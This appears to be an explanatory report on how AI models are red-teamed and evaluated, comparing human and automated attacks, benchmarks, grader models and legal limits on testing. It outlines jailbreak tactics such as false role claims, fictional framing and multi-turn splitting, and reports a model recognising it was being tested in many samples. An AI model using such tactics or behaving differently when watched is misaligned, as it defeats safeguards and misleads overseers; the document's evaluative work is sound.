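# From human red-teaming to standardised AI evaluation, and what human feedback costs

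## How AI models are tested, and where people do the work

Red-teaming an AI model means giving it adversarial inputs, chosen because they may make it fail, to find harmful or unwanted behaviour. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, red-team a new model before they release it and usually continue afterwards. They also test it on fixed sets of questions and pay people to judge its answers.

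Until a few years ago, people wrote most of the attacks used to test AI models and graded most of the open-ended answers. Other models now do much of both, which saves money and time. It also reduces how much disturbing material people have to read and often write. Anyone who plans these tests, or judges whether a developer ran them well, has to work out which parts of the work models can take over and what is lost when they do.

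### One request, tested several ways

Suppose a chatbot gives the public general health information, and a user with type 1 diabetes asks it for a plan to come off insulin and manage on a herbal diet. Following such a plan could kill the user, so the developer wants the chatbot to explain the danger and tell the user to see a doctor, however the request is worded.

A red-teamer, a person who tries to make the model produce harmful output, would probably start by asking for it outright. If the chatbot declines, she might claim to be a nurse who needs it for a training leaflet, ask for a short story in which a healer writes it out, or spread the request over ten innocent-looking messages. When something works, she records the wording and the reply. Unlike the questions in a written exam, each attempt depends on the last answer. Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025), in *Paradigms of AI Evaluation*,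 a survey of more than 125 papers, describe red-teaming as interactive and place it in a tradition of testing that looks for the worst case, while other traditions report an average.

In automated red-teaming, a program or another model writes and refines the attacks. The developer gives an attacker model a goal, such as getting the insulin plan. The attacker sends an opening message and uses the reply to try again, thousands of times if the developer will pay for the computing. OpenAI calls its own attacker GPT-Red. In one test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the company's flagship model, attackers adapt over several turns, and the model passes at n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This standard is hard to meet, but it is the right one for a patient attacker. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of working, at least one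 in a hundred attempts would succeed about 63% of the time. An attack success rate, the share of attacks or of attacked goals that produce the unwanted output, is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many tries the tester allowed.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a fixed way of scoring the answers. For the health chatbot, it might hold five hundred patients' questions, including the insulin one, each with a doctor's list of points that a good answer makes or avoids. Every model gets the same questions, so a difference in scores should come from the models. Burden and colleagues also list the drawbacks: public questions leak into training data, developers end up tuning their models to the test, and a score applies only to the kind of question in the set. A chatbot could answer the insulin question perfectly as written and still give the plan to the "nurse". Benchmarks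 also become less useful over time. OpenAI thinks HealthBench, a public benchmark for health answers that is little more than a year old, is already close to the point where noise hides the differences between the best models.

A rater is a person paid to label, compare or score model outputs, and a model grader is a model that scores them in a rater's place. Given the chatbot's reply and the doctor's list, a grader can tick off the points for all five hundred answers in minutes. A person still has to check whether its ticks match those a doctor would have made.

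A standardised evaluation fixes the items, the procedure, the scoring or the reporting so that readers can compare results from different developers. Using the same questions is not enough. Long answers tend to score higher on HealthBench, so OpenAI corrects for length. An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score, and each 500 characters above or below that lowers or raises the score by 2.99 points out of 100. For GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper relative of Astra that gives short answers, the correction raises the score from 47.1 to 53.2. If a rival published raw scores on the same questions, they would have the same name but measure something different. OpenAI warns that even its own older safety scores are mostly not comparable with its new ones, because the policies, graders and datasets have changed.

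### What people's judgements do

Human feedback means people's judgements of model outputs, and developers use it in two places.

One is training. A language model first learns to predict text from a vast body of writing, and at that stage it may continue the insulin request in any direction, the deadly plan included. Preference training narrows this down. OpenAI set out the now familiar recipe in its 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Raters see a request with two answers, say a week-by-week schedule for cutting insulin and a warning with advice to call a doctor, and pick the better one. From many thousands of such picks the developer trains a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a number r. The usual formula ties the numbers to the picks:

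P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the two numbers are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of winning, and if A leads by two points, it should win about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit what the raters chose. The chatbot then answers new requests, the reward model scores the answers, and further training pushes the chatbot towards high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates the raters' preferences, so if training pushes hard enough for high scores, the chatbot finds answers that score well but that no rater would have liked.

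Preference training already reduces the work people do. A reward model learns from a limited number of human choices, then scores millions of answers that nobody will read. It learns the raters' blind spots as well as their good judgement, so if they could not tell a safe insulin dose from an unsafe one, the reward model cannot either.

The other use is evaluation. A rater reads the chatbot's insulin answer and scores it for safety, or marks whether it breaks the developer's rules, and the result goes into a report. Raters read answers the same way in training, but a bad label there slightly changes how the chatbot behaves towards every user, while one in evaluation misleads whoever decides whether to release the chatbot.

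The insulin request is mild. Developers run the same procedures on requests about suicide, torture and the sexual abuse of children, where the demands on people differ more between jobs. People who write attacks have to imagine the abuse, describe it and then read the model's response. People who label outputs read material that someone else chose, in whatever quantity the task requires. People who check a model grader have less to read, but they still have to read severe material to find out whether the grader can be trusted on it, and they will probably spend most of their time on borderline cases.

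### From war games to attacker models

In a 2025 account of a workshop on AI testing, CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, traces the term "red-teaming" to American military war games in which "blue teams" fought enemy "red teams". Computer security borrowed the term for exercises in which skilled hackers try to break into a particular network or building. AI developers then adopted it in a looser sense. The workshop's participants agreed that there were no best practices for red-teaming AI, and researchers still dispute whether it has to be adversarial. CSET stresses that red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot prove that none does.

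Developers first tried to get round this limit by using more testers. In 2022 Anthropic, the company behind Claude, had crowdworkers attack its models and published tens of thousands of the attempts. The largest public exercise of the period followed in August 2023 at DEF CON, a yearly hacker convention in Las Vegas. With support from the White House, the convention's AI Village and the non-profits Humane Intelligence and SeedAI let visitors attack models from eight companies. Each participant had 50 minutes at a laptop and a board of challenges, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit-card number or to state a falsehood as fact. About 2,200 people took part and held more than 17,000 conversations with the models.

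The exercise brought in testers whom no developer would have hired, which is CSET's main argument for public red-teaming. CSET also cites the expertise and awareness it builds. But fifty minutes is very little time for a difficult attack, and a convention crowd in Las Vegas is not a representative sample of chatbot users. The exercise would also be hard to repeat for every new model.

Automation was under way by then. Researchers at DeepMind had shown in 2022 that one language model could write test questions for another. Programs that search for jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's training to refuse) soon followed, as did shared benchmarks for comparing attacks and defences, such as HarmBench (2024). Developers now use such programs to build safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes how the company used intensive automated red-teaming to find universal jailbreaks, which work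 on many forbidden requests without a redesign, and then strengthened the safeguards of an earlier model, GPT-5.6, against them.

### What developers disclosed in September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. The documents around the two launches are the most recent evidence of who does which parts of the testing.

Most of Astra's testing was automated. Attacker models wrote the prompts in OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks, where Astra refused 98.2% of the severe biological requests and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 10.3%. The gap overstates Astra's improvement, as OpenAI more or less concedes, because the attackers had built those prompts to beat earlier models. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training data, which partly addresses the concern that Astra was trained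 to pass this particular test. Simulated users held long conversations with the model about mental health and self-harm. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, a monitoring model labelled the misbehaviour.

People still took part in many of the tests. Human red-teamers produced some of the hard requests OpenAI uses to compare Astra with its predecessor. Virologists wrote and reviewed laboratory questions, and specialists in biology and cybersecurity validated the cases used to test the misuse monitor. Security experts watched Astra attack a browser and an operating system. They were told to keep the test safe and give Astra no hints. Four private firms used human expertise and automated methods to look for jailbreaks, and found none that met OpenAI's criteria.

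OpenAI's figures for all this effort are lopsided, as the main body of its card shows.

| Part of the work on Astra | Size or time disclosed |
|---|---|
| One portion of the automated red-teaming | about 200,000 GPU-hours, for the tested model alone |
| Virologists who set the human comparison on one question set | 36 people |
| PhD scientists who did so on two other laboratory tests | 19 and 12 people |
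| Outside experts surveyed on biological danger thresholds | 14 people |
| Workshop on future biological risks | 25 people, two days |
| Apollo Research, an outside evaluator | three days |
| Four private red-teaming firms | no headcount, no hours |
| OpenAI's own human red-teamers | no headcount, no hours |
| Raters | no headcount, no hours |

A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one graphics processor, so the first row equals about 23 years on a single chip, not counting the computing that the attackers used. OpenAI reports how many experts it compares the model with and how many it consults, but not how many people attack the model or rate its answers. For the browser test, it gives the time the model took, 29 hours to a first working attack and 12 more to adapt it, but not the time spent by the experts who worked with it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) reports that nearly 200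 early-access partners gave feedback on real uses, which is closer to a product trial than to red-teaming.

Anthropic also relies on automation. Its *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes an automated behavioural audit, which runs the model through thousands of simulated scenarios, as the company's most comprehensive test of alignment, or how well a model's conduct matches its developer's intentions. It also names two outside evaluators, Frontier Design and METR, a non-profit that measures what models can do. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 cites external testing to support the company's view that the model remains far from replacing its researchers.

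Outside testing can be quite limited, however. METR (2026) had unpaid access to Opus 5.5 for 10 business days and ran five tasks to learn how far the model might speed up AI research. METR calls the evaluation preliminary and did not assess alignment, and Anthropic had the chance to edit the summary before METR approved it. Evaluators had even less time with Astra. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, got four business days, although a voluntary standard among evaluators says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Apollo had three days, and Astra's written reasoning showed evaluation awareness, meaning that it recognised it was being tested, in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the setting. Apollo therefore concluded that the little misbehaviour it saw was not substantial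 evidence about the model's alignment either way.

Testing has therefore shifted only partly away from people. Attacker models generate attacks in large numbers and model graders do much of the marking, but people still write many of the hard cases, decide what counts as harm and provide the expertise against which developers measure a model. The extent of the shift is harder to determine because OpenAI publishes the computing hours used for the attacks but not the hours people worked.

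Whoever plans tests for the health chatbot has to decide whether to search for the insulin plan using people, an attacker model, a fixed set of questions or some mix of these. The planner also has to decide who will read the chatbot's answers, and on what terms, since a cheaper test may only shift the unpleasant reading to a contractor's staff. Six companies promised in a voluntary White House accord that September to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but that promise did not settle how much of the testing should be the same for every developer. Questions written for one chatbot will suit that chatbot best, but nobody will be able to compare its score with those of other chatbots.

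## Choosing between human and automated red-teaming

The developer of the health chatbot can test for the insulin plan because somebody put it in the threat model, the stated list of harms, attackers and settings that a test covers. Red-teamers search for ways to elicit the listed harms, trying every wording and disguise that might get the insulin plan out of the chatbot. They also discover harms that the list leaves out. Suppose the list omits religious fasting. A user with type 1 diabetes asks how to change his doses to fast through Ramadan, and the chatbot gives him a schedule that could put him in hospital. A diabetes nurse in Jakarta might think to ask that question on her first morning of testing, while an attacker model with the goal of getting the insulin plan could run for a month without generating it.

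The best-known comparisons of human and automated red-teaming measure how well each finds attacks that meet a definition of success the test's designers chose in advance. Programs do well at this, but the comparisons don't test whether programs can discover new kinds of failure. They therefore can't support the conclusion, which some readers have drawn, that developers will soon manage without human red-teamers.

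### Searching a known list

Dreadnode, a security company, runs Crucible, a website where anyone can practise attacking AI systems. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) compared the attacks that players made by hand with those they automated, using 400 days of records in which 1,674 people made 214,271 attempts at 30 challenges. In a typical challenge, the player tries to get a language model to reveal a secret string of characters. Fewer than 2% of the attempts worked, but players succeeded in 49% of cases when all of one player's attempts at one challenge are counted as a single case.

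Players could type into a chat window or send their attempts from a program.

| How the player worked on the challenge | Cases | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| By hand only | about 6,300 | 47.6% |
| With a program only | 160 | 76.9% |
| Partly by hand, partly with a program | 187 | 63.1% |

The paper's headline figure for automation, 69.5%, combines the last two rows. But a player still wrote each program, or adapted Crucible's sample code, and decided what it should try. The study therefore compares people who use programs with people who don't, and doesn't show how well a program would do without a person.

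Skill probably explains some of the gap. A player who can write an attack program is likely to know more about these systems than one who cannot, and nobody assigned players to a method. Mulla and colleagues also point out that a player has little reason to write a program for a challenge that takes five minutes by hand, so players automate mainly when it is worth the effort.

The comparison also depends on how the researchers sorted the records, because they had to infer from a player's behaviour whether a program was involved. In their first pass, they counted a session with more than 1,000 requests as automated and one with ten or fewer as manual, and they used a classifier and two language models to help sort the less obvious ones. A visitor who lost interest after five tries would therefore usually count as a failure of manual red-teaming. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and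 manual ones 8.0, so much of the programs' advantage may come from persistence. That persistence is still useful, since one program solved its challenge on the 614th attempt, long after most people would have stopped.

When people succeeded by hand, the median time from first attempt to success was 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 minutes when they used a program. The paper calls this 5.2 times faster, although the two medians differ by a factor of nearly eight. Here, too, the easy challenges make manual play look better, since people have no need to write a program for a challenge they have just solved by hand.

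A second Dreadnode study, *AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025), used no human players. It gave 70 Crucible challenges to 12 language models, which wrote and ran their own code. Nearly all the models got ten runs at each challenge, with up to 100 steps a run. A run succeeded only if the model submitted the right secret string. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, solving 43 challenges at least once and succeeding in 47% of its runs. Averaged over all 12 models, the success rate was 32% on easy challenges, 11% on medium ones and under 2% on hard ones. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do a good deal better.

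The paper's most striking claim is that the models were more than 5,000 times faster than people on hard challenges. This is hard to believe as a measure of effort. On one challenge that 82% of players solved, people took 41.6 hours on average and the models about a minute. On another, the human average was 2,440 hours, or more than 100 days. Mulla and colleagues say that Crucible's clock starts at a player's first attempt and runs through every break, so a player who tries once and returns two weeks later to solve the challenge adds two weeks to the total. A few such players can greatly raise the average. The models were surely faster, but nobody can tell from these figures by how much.

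People and models evidently get stuck in different places, which is a reason to use both when missing a weakness would have serious consequences. Five of 90 players solved the 2,440-hour challenge, and none of the models did. No model solved a much easier challenge either, though 99 of 444 players did. But three models solved a challenge that 65 of 69 players failed, in one run out of ten, and one of these was a small open model that solved almost none of the other challenges.

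Whether a developer uses human or automated red-teaming, the attacker should be free to adapt to the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 paper by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, showed that defences which stop fixed attacks often fail against adaptive ones.

### What a successful attack costs

The usual argument for automating red-teaming is that it costs less. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) sets out the common complaint that manual red-teaming needs skilled people, long planning and a lot of time, so organisations cannot afford to do it often or on a large scale. The review, by three employees of the IT-services company Infosys, states this general complaint more strongly than it supports it with evidence.

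*AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that automates red-teaming of personal AI assistants such as OpenClaw, which keep files and memories from one task to the next. The program writes an everyday task and an attack on it, creates the files and web pages the assistant will need, and runs the case to check that it works. Over 30% of its attacks were effective, at a generation cost of less than $0.10 per successful attack. This figure almost certainly excludes the salaries of the eleven researchers who designed the system, so it reflects the cost of generating another attack once the program exists.

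To compare this with a person's work, a planner needs two numbers for each side:

cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ success rate

In an example with invented prices, a red-teamer costs $60 an hour and makes 30 attempts an hour, or $2 per attempt. If 2% of attempts work, roughly the rate on Crucible, each success costs $100. A program that costs one cent per attempt and succeeds once in a thousand tries costs $10 per success. The person would get twenty times as many successes from the same number of attempts, but the program would get ten times as many from the same budget.

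Setting up the program also costs money. If an engineer charges $5,000 to connect it to the chatbot and tune it, ten successes cost $510 each, and the program becomes cheaper than the person only from the 56th success onwards. Working by hand may well be better value for a product that the developer will test once, but almost certainly not for one that changes every fortnight.

The formula also assumes that all successes are equally valuable. Fifty-six rewordings of a single trick reveal one weakness, and the developer will fix them together. Programs that get a reward for each success tend to repeat what worked, so Li and colleagues have theirs record past attacks and avoid similar ones. People also repeat themselves, especially when they work from the same instructions. To judge a price per successful attack, readers therefore need to know how many different failures the attacks revealed.

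The choice of human testers can also determine whether a study finds that people or programs do better. On Crucible, the median player made 18 attempts and the busiest made 37,698, about 18% of the total. About 41% of players never solved anything. A program that beats the typical player may lose badly to the five people who solved the 2,440-hour challenge. Readers can therefore learn very little from a comparison with *human red-teaming* in its title until they know who the humans were, what they had tried before and whether anybody paid them.

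Red-teaming has no standard definition of success, so there is no agreed measure for comparing humans with programs. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) points out this lack of a definition and takes it as a reason for automation to complement human judgement instead of replacing it. A fair trial of search alone would assign testers of known skill at random, give both sides the same money and count the distinct weaknesses each found. Neither Dreadnode study did this. Their results make it fairly safe to say that programs are the cheaper way to try a great many variations of a known attack, but do not show that a program would find more than a good red-teamer using a program of her own.

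### Harms missing from the list

AutoRedClaw avoids repeating the same searches by counting its samples for each of 1,080 combinations and turning to the neglected ones. Li and colleagues built these combinations from nine categories of risk, twelve attack strategies, two stages and five parts of the assistant that an attacker might corrupt. The program can fill gaps among these combinations, but the researchers chose the nine risk categories, so a person has to notice if a tenth kind of harm matters to users.

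Automated attackers are becoming less dependent on their original categories. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker built at NVIDIA that takes any goal a person can put into words. For each goal, a large model writes specific examples and a marking scheme. A much smaller model is then trained to attack, and is rewarded whenever a grader model judges that the target has done what the goal describes. On goals left out of training, the trained attacker succeeded more often than the same model without the training. The developer of the health chatbot could therefore type in "unsafe advice about fasting with diabetes" and get serious attacks the same day, though someone still has to supply the goal.

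The reward can also narrow the range of harms such an attacker tests for. Padmakumar and colleagues warn that an attacker trained against an ordinary content-safety grader may end up producing only profanity, even if the grader recognises many other kinds of harm. If that attacker found a low failure rate, the developer would learn almost nothing about the harms its attacks no longer covered. The NVIDIA researchers still call human red-teaming "highly desirable" and describe their method as complementary to it.

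Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, argues most directly that better search will not solve this problem. He calls it the threat-model coverage gap, the difference between the people a threat model's writers had in mind and the people who use the system. Teams that build benchmarks decide which harms, attacks and settings to include, and so far they have mostly worked in English and assumed American or British law and Western institutions. A test built from their list will seldom find a harm that the list lacks. Searching the list harder with an automated attacker cannot reveal the omission, because noticing it usually takes familiarity with a place where the harm happens. Gaikwad concludes that developers need evaluators whose circumstances differ from their own, and he presents this as a point about method that holds regardless of one's views on fairness.

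He draws support from two older fields, cryptography and medicine. For years, academic cryptographers judged systems by their mathematics, but in 1993 Ross Anderson found that almost all the cash machine fraud he examined came from faulty implementation, careless deployment and exploited human procedures. In medicine, manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through a finger, mostly on light-skinned people. A 2020 study found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white ones. In both cases experts had tested carefully, and the tests were sound for what they covered. The examples show that gaps in testing can last for decades, but not how large the gap is for language models.

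The last step of the argument, that automation cannot find the missing entry, seems the weakest. Language models have read a great deal about both Ramadan and diabetes, and a developer could simply ask one which harms a threat model has forgotten. Perhaps its suggestions would be as good as the nurse's. Gaikwad accepts that this is a matter for experiment and names three results that would count against him:

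- An automated attacker confined to an English-centred list finds harms specific to non-Western settings as often as evaluators from those settings do.
- The harms that English benchmarks miss turn out to be spread at random across languages and jurisdictions.
- Channels for reporting incidents show no bias by language or access, and deal with harms in other languages as quickly as with harms in English.

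Nobody seems to have run the experiment that the first of these calls for, although it would settle more than the other two.

Gaikwad's own experiment is relevant to the second. He took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, which is in English, and used a model to translate them into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. He gave all six versions to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, and used a smaller model to label the answers safe or unsafe. The experiment ran on one consumer computer in about two hours. He left 25 copyright requests out of the results because the model could recite song lyrics in English but could not write fluent ones in Yoruba, so its apparent safety in Yoruba only reflected a lack of ability.

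On the remaining 75 requests, the model gave no unsafe answers in English. In the other languages it gave 35 unsafe answers to 375 prompts, or 9.3%, ranging from five in Tagalog to eight each in Swahili and Bengali. Of the 35 unsafe answers, 24 came from a group of 25 requests that include background text.

The result is only suggestive because it comes from a single independent author and a single small model, far weaker than those behind commercial chatbots. No native speaker checked the translations or the labels. The 24% failure rate for Yoruba on the requests with background text rests on six answers that only a machine has judged. Gaikwad regards his figures as a lower bound because translation removes slang, local allusions and other features that make real attacks work. But a grader that handles Yoruba poorly could also have inflated the figures by marking confused answers as unsafe,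 so the true rate might be higher or lower. Such errors are common enough in model graders to need separate treatment.

The evidence that the model fails less often in English than in the other languages is weaker than Gaikwad's p-value of 0.0013 suggests. That value means a result this lopsided would be very unlikely if the failure rates were equal, but the calculation treats the 375 prompts as independent when they are 75 requests in five translations. A few requests that the model handles badly could account for many of the 35 failures. Zero failures out of 75 is also compatible with a true English failure rate of up to about 4%.

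A more basic difficulty is that every harm in the experiment was already on HarmBench's list. The experiment shows that a search in English misses failures in Hindi, which is a good reason to test in Hindi, but it does not show anyone discovering a harm missing from the list. Once Gaikwad had decided to look at other languages, the rest of the experiment was automated, using a translation model and a model grader. This fits a modest version of his thesis, in which people choose where programs should look, but it does not support the stronger version, in which people from those settings find things that a program in the same language would miss.

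Gaikwad also cites UbuntuGuard, a benchmark built from questions by 155 African experts, which indicates that English-centred tests overstate how safe models are in African languages. MM-ART, an automated method that Gaikwad cites, found up to 195% more safety failures in long non-English conversations than in single English questions, but the comparison changed both language and length, so it can't separate their effects. Srivastava and colleagues report that JailBench, a Chinese benchmark, exposed weaknesses that English datasets had missed. All three results are consistent with English tests missing some safety failures in other languages, but it is still unknown how much of the gap a developer could close by translating its existing tests and how much would need local people.

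Gaikwad argues that if developers release a model without a complete list of harms and rely on users to report the missing ones, faster fixes will mostly improve protection for people who already had it. Incident databases rely largely on news in English, so a harm in rural Nigeria is less likely to enter them than the same harm in Ohio. He does think fixes after release may have helped. In 2023 researchers got unsafe answers from GPT-4 79% of the time with translated prompts, compared with his 9.3%, and later fixes may explain part of the fall, though the models and methods differ too much to be sure.

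That answer works better for public databases than for a company's own records. A chatbot's developer can monitor conversations in Yoruba without waiting for a newspaper to report on them, but the same problem arises if its monitoring doesn't work well in Yoruba. Some harms also need to be caught before they happen. If the developer first learns about the fasting problem when a user is admitted to hospital, a test added afterwards can't help that user.

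Gaikwad proposes separate scores for how thoroughly a tester searches the stated threat model and how quickly testing reveals new categories of harm. A developer can start without new tools by recording whether the threat model already covered each finding. If six weeks of human red-teaming produce only findings that it covered, the developer has either paid people for work a program could have done or hired people who think too much like its own staff.

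### When nobody may run the test

So far the choice has been about cost and coverage. For AI-generated child sexual abuse material, the law largely determines the choice, and it restricts automated testing as much as human testing. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) describe how this affects testing in *Position*, a paper from Carnegie Mellon University and the child-safety organisation Thorn that deals mainly with image generators and American law. The main American reporting centre received more than 440,000 reports of AI-generated material related to child exploitation in the first half of 2025.

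In the United States, deliberately generating this material is a crime even when the purpose is to prevent it, so red-teamers cannot legally ask a model for it. Developers test stand-ins instead or, according to Kale and colleagues, avoid such testing entirely. Using an attacker model would spare people from seeing the images, but the company would still have produced them if an attack succeeded.

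The organisations that know how to red-team an image generator are not allowed to do it. AI developers are generally not allowed to possess the material or train on it, apart from narrow exceptions, though they can get hashes, digital fingerprints that let them recognise known images. Reporting hotlines are allowed to hold the material and train detection systems on it, but not to generate any, so they cannot directly test what a model will produce. Law enforcement is allowed to do all of this but often lacks the money or the technical expertise.

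Benchmarks face the same problem, because sharing the relevant images would itself be an offence. Kale and colleagues say that no standardised evaluation dataset exists, and that even the few organisations with lawful access to the images have no public benchmark for comparing their detection tools. Outsiders therefore find it very hard to check a developer's claim that its model is safe in this respect. Developers' test prompts may also be unrealistic, since most developers have no data on how offenders behave.

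Tests with harmless stand-ins can answer some questions. One worry is that a model that has learned two lawful concepts separately may combine them into something unlawful. Kale and colleagues tested this mechanism by training image models on pictures of people with blonde hair and pictures of people in glasses, but none of people with both. The models could still produce blonde people in glasses. This is evidence that removing the worst images from the training data may not be enough. It does not show whether a developer's finished model, with its filters and refusal training, would resist a determined offender. Only a direct test would show that, and Kale and colleagues want lawmakers to let vetted institutions run such tests under secure conditions. They also suggest research into methods that examine a model without completing an image.

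Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 creates an offence covering image generators made for child sexual abuse and lets ministers exempt testers. It received Royal Assent on 29 April, according to *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026), a summary by the law firm Kingsley Napley. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* says the Secretary of State can permit relevant organisations to possess such generators for an appropriate purpose, such as finding out what they can do. A government press release, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline, as possible authorised testers. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, says testing will take place under strict conditions.

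The Act lets ministers authorise particular organisations to do such testing, but does not make it lawful for others, so a developer needs its own authorisation before anyone starts. A British authorisation would be no defence in an American court. Until it is authorised, the developer can test lawful stand-ins, check its training data against hash lists and work with a hotline. It should also state in its safety report that it has not tested the model directly, since readers may otherwise assume the model passed.

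This work can seriously harm the people who are allowed to do it, and Kale and colleagues list trauma among the reasons to minimise human exposure. They also note that image generators are especially vulnerable to unusual prompts and that offenders keep finding new ways round safeguards, both of which call for inventive human testers. Authorisation would remove the legal obstacle, but developers would still face a difficult choice about who does the testing.

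### Matching the method to the job

For an ordinary product, a sensible order is to have people who know the users extend the threat model, then run an automated attacker over it, then bring in skilled red-teamers for whatever the attacker fails to break. Mulla and colleagues recommend a similar mix of human strategy and automated repetition, but their data do not really test it. Players who combined the two did worse than those who used only a program, but the players who combined them may have turned to a program because they were already stuck.

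A small developer may not be able to afford all three stages. If it has to choose, it should probably base the choice on the consequences of leaving a harm off its list. A shop's chatbot that answers questions about deliveries has a short and fairly obvious list, and an automated search will cover most of what matters. The health chatbot's list is long and incomplete, and a week with nurses and patients from the places where people will use it will probably be more useful than another hundred thousand automated attempts. Developers should also be slow to let their human red-teamers go after a good automated result. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* warns that the way companies automate may limit their chances to build up the human side of the work, and a company that needs experienced people in a hurry may not find them.

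| Situation | Method | Reason | Sign that the choice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harms are known and the model changes often | Automated red-teaming on every version | Repetition is cheap once the program works | A good red-teamer finds a new weakness within a day, or most of the program's successes are rewordings of one attack |
| The product is new, or is entering a new country or language | People who know the users first, then an automated search of what they found | A program needs someone to name the goal | Every human finding was already on the list, or early complaints concern harms that nobody listed |
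| The automated attacker has stopped finding anything, and a missed weakness would be serious | Skilled red-teamers with programs of their own | People and models get stuck in different places | The experts only repeat attacks that the program had already tried |
| The developer will test once, on a small budget | A few experienced people working by hand | Set-up costs outweigh the savings | The testers run out of time while still trying variations of one idea |
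| The material is lawful but distressing | Automated attacks, with people reading a limited sample | Fewer people see it | The sample contains failures that the model grader passed |
| The law forbids producing the output | Lawful stand-ins, and direct tests only by an authorised body | Automating an illegal test does not make it legal | Nobody can produce the authorisation, or hotlines report real cases from a model that passed on stand-ins |

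## Turning red-team findings into a repeatable test

Suppose the diabetes nurse in Jakarta has found that the chatbot's Ramadan schedule for her imaginary patient keeps his midday insulin. He would eat nothing between dawn and sunset, so his blood sugar could fall dangerously low. The developer can retrain the chatbot and ask her to try again, but it will release another version in six weeks and another after that, and it can't hire a nurse every time. It needs a test that a program can run on each version and that would still catch this failure.

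According to Anthropic's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024), experts first wrote down a threat model and probed the AI model ad hoc, then settled on a standard method as they learned what worked. A language model then wrote hundreds or thousands of variations of their inputs. Anthropic used this procedure for national-security risks and for elections. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar routine, in which people write a seed set of prompts and a model extends it.

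Attacker models have since taken over some of the experts' work too, as in OpenAI's jailbreak tests of GPT-6 Astra. But whether a person or a model writes the first attack, someone still has to decide what counts as the same failure, how many tries to allow and how to score the answers.

### Briefing the testers

Before a campaign, OpenAI's staff ask what the risk is, who might be harmed and who or what would cause it. Red-teamers then get a description of the model and its safeguards, a list of priority areas and a format for their reports. Ahmad and colleagues say that testers looking for new risks often get open-ended instructions, while more structured campaigns may fix the topics and threat models in advance. The developer also has to choose which version to provide. An early version without safeguards shows what the model can do, but its failures may no longer occur by release, so findings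 meant for a lasting test should come from a version close to the finished product.

A narrow brief can rule out a finding like the nurse's. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who do red-teaming or work closely with it. One worked at a large social media platform on a team of four, where each member monitored a separate set of keywords and the team discussed nothing beyond those keywords. Interviewees gave vague and inconsistent answers when asked whom they were trying to protect, and few used any research on users. The sample is small, and more than half had done the work for less than a year, so the interviews show that such briefs exist but not how common they are.

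Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, tried to measure how much the wording of a brief matters. They reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 of them manual. The briefs ranged from a single line to more than 500 words. Some included complete worked attacks, and some did not specify what would count as harmful.

The researchers took five real briefs written for human red-teamers and had a language model rewrite each one for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the levels were "physical harm", loss of life, and instructions for making a particular poison. An attacker model wrote 100 attacks from each of the 45 resulting briefs, refined them automatically and tried them on five open models. That made 22,500 attacks, and a model grader scored the 20,812 usable replies.

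| Feature of the brief | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Harm named broadly / in some detail / very specifically | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| With worked examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With a definition of the harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |

The dip at the middle level of detail comes partly from averaging across types of harm. For physical harm and harm to people's autonomy, the success rate fell steadily as the brief became more specific. It recovered only for psychological harm. On GLM-5.2, which has strong refusals, broad briefs about physical harm worked 13.9% of the time, while both narrower kinds worked about 5% of the time.

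These results are a weak guide to briefing people, because every attacker was a model. Feffer and colleagues say that simulations cannot replace studies with human participants. The rows on examples and definitions are less reliable than the row on detail. Each of the five original briefs either had examples or didn't, so the examples row compares a handful of texts that differ in many other ways. The effects are modest, since the measured features of the briefs explain only about 6% of the variation in results. The pattern still held when the researchers repeated the work with a stronger commercial model, first as attacker and then as target.

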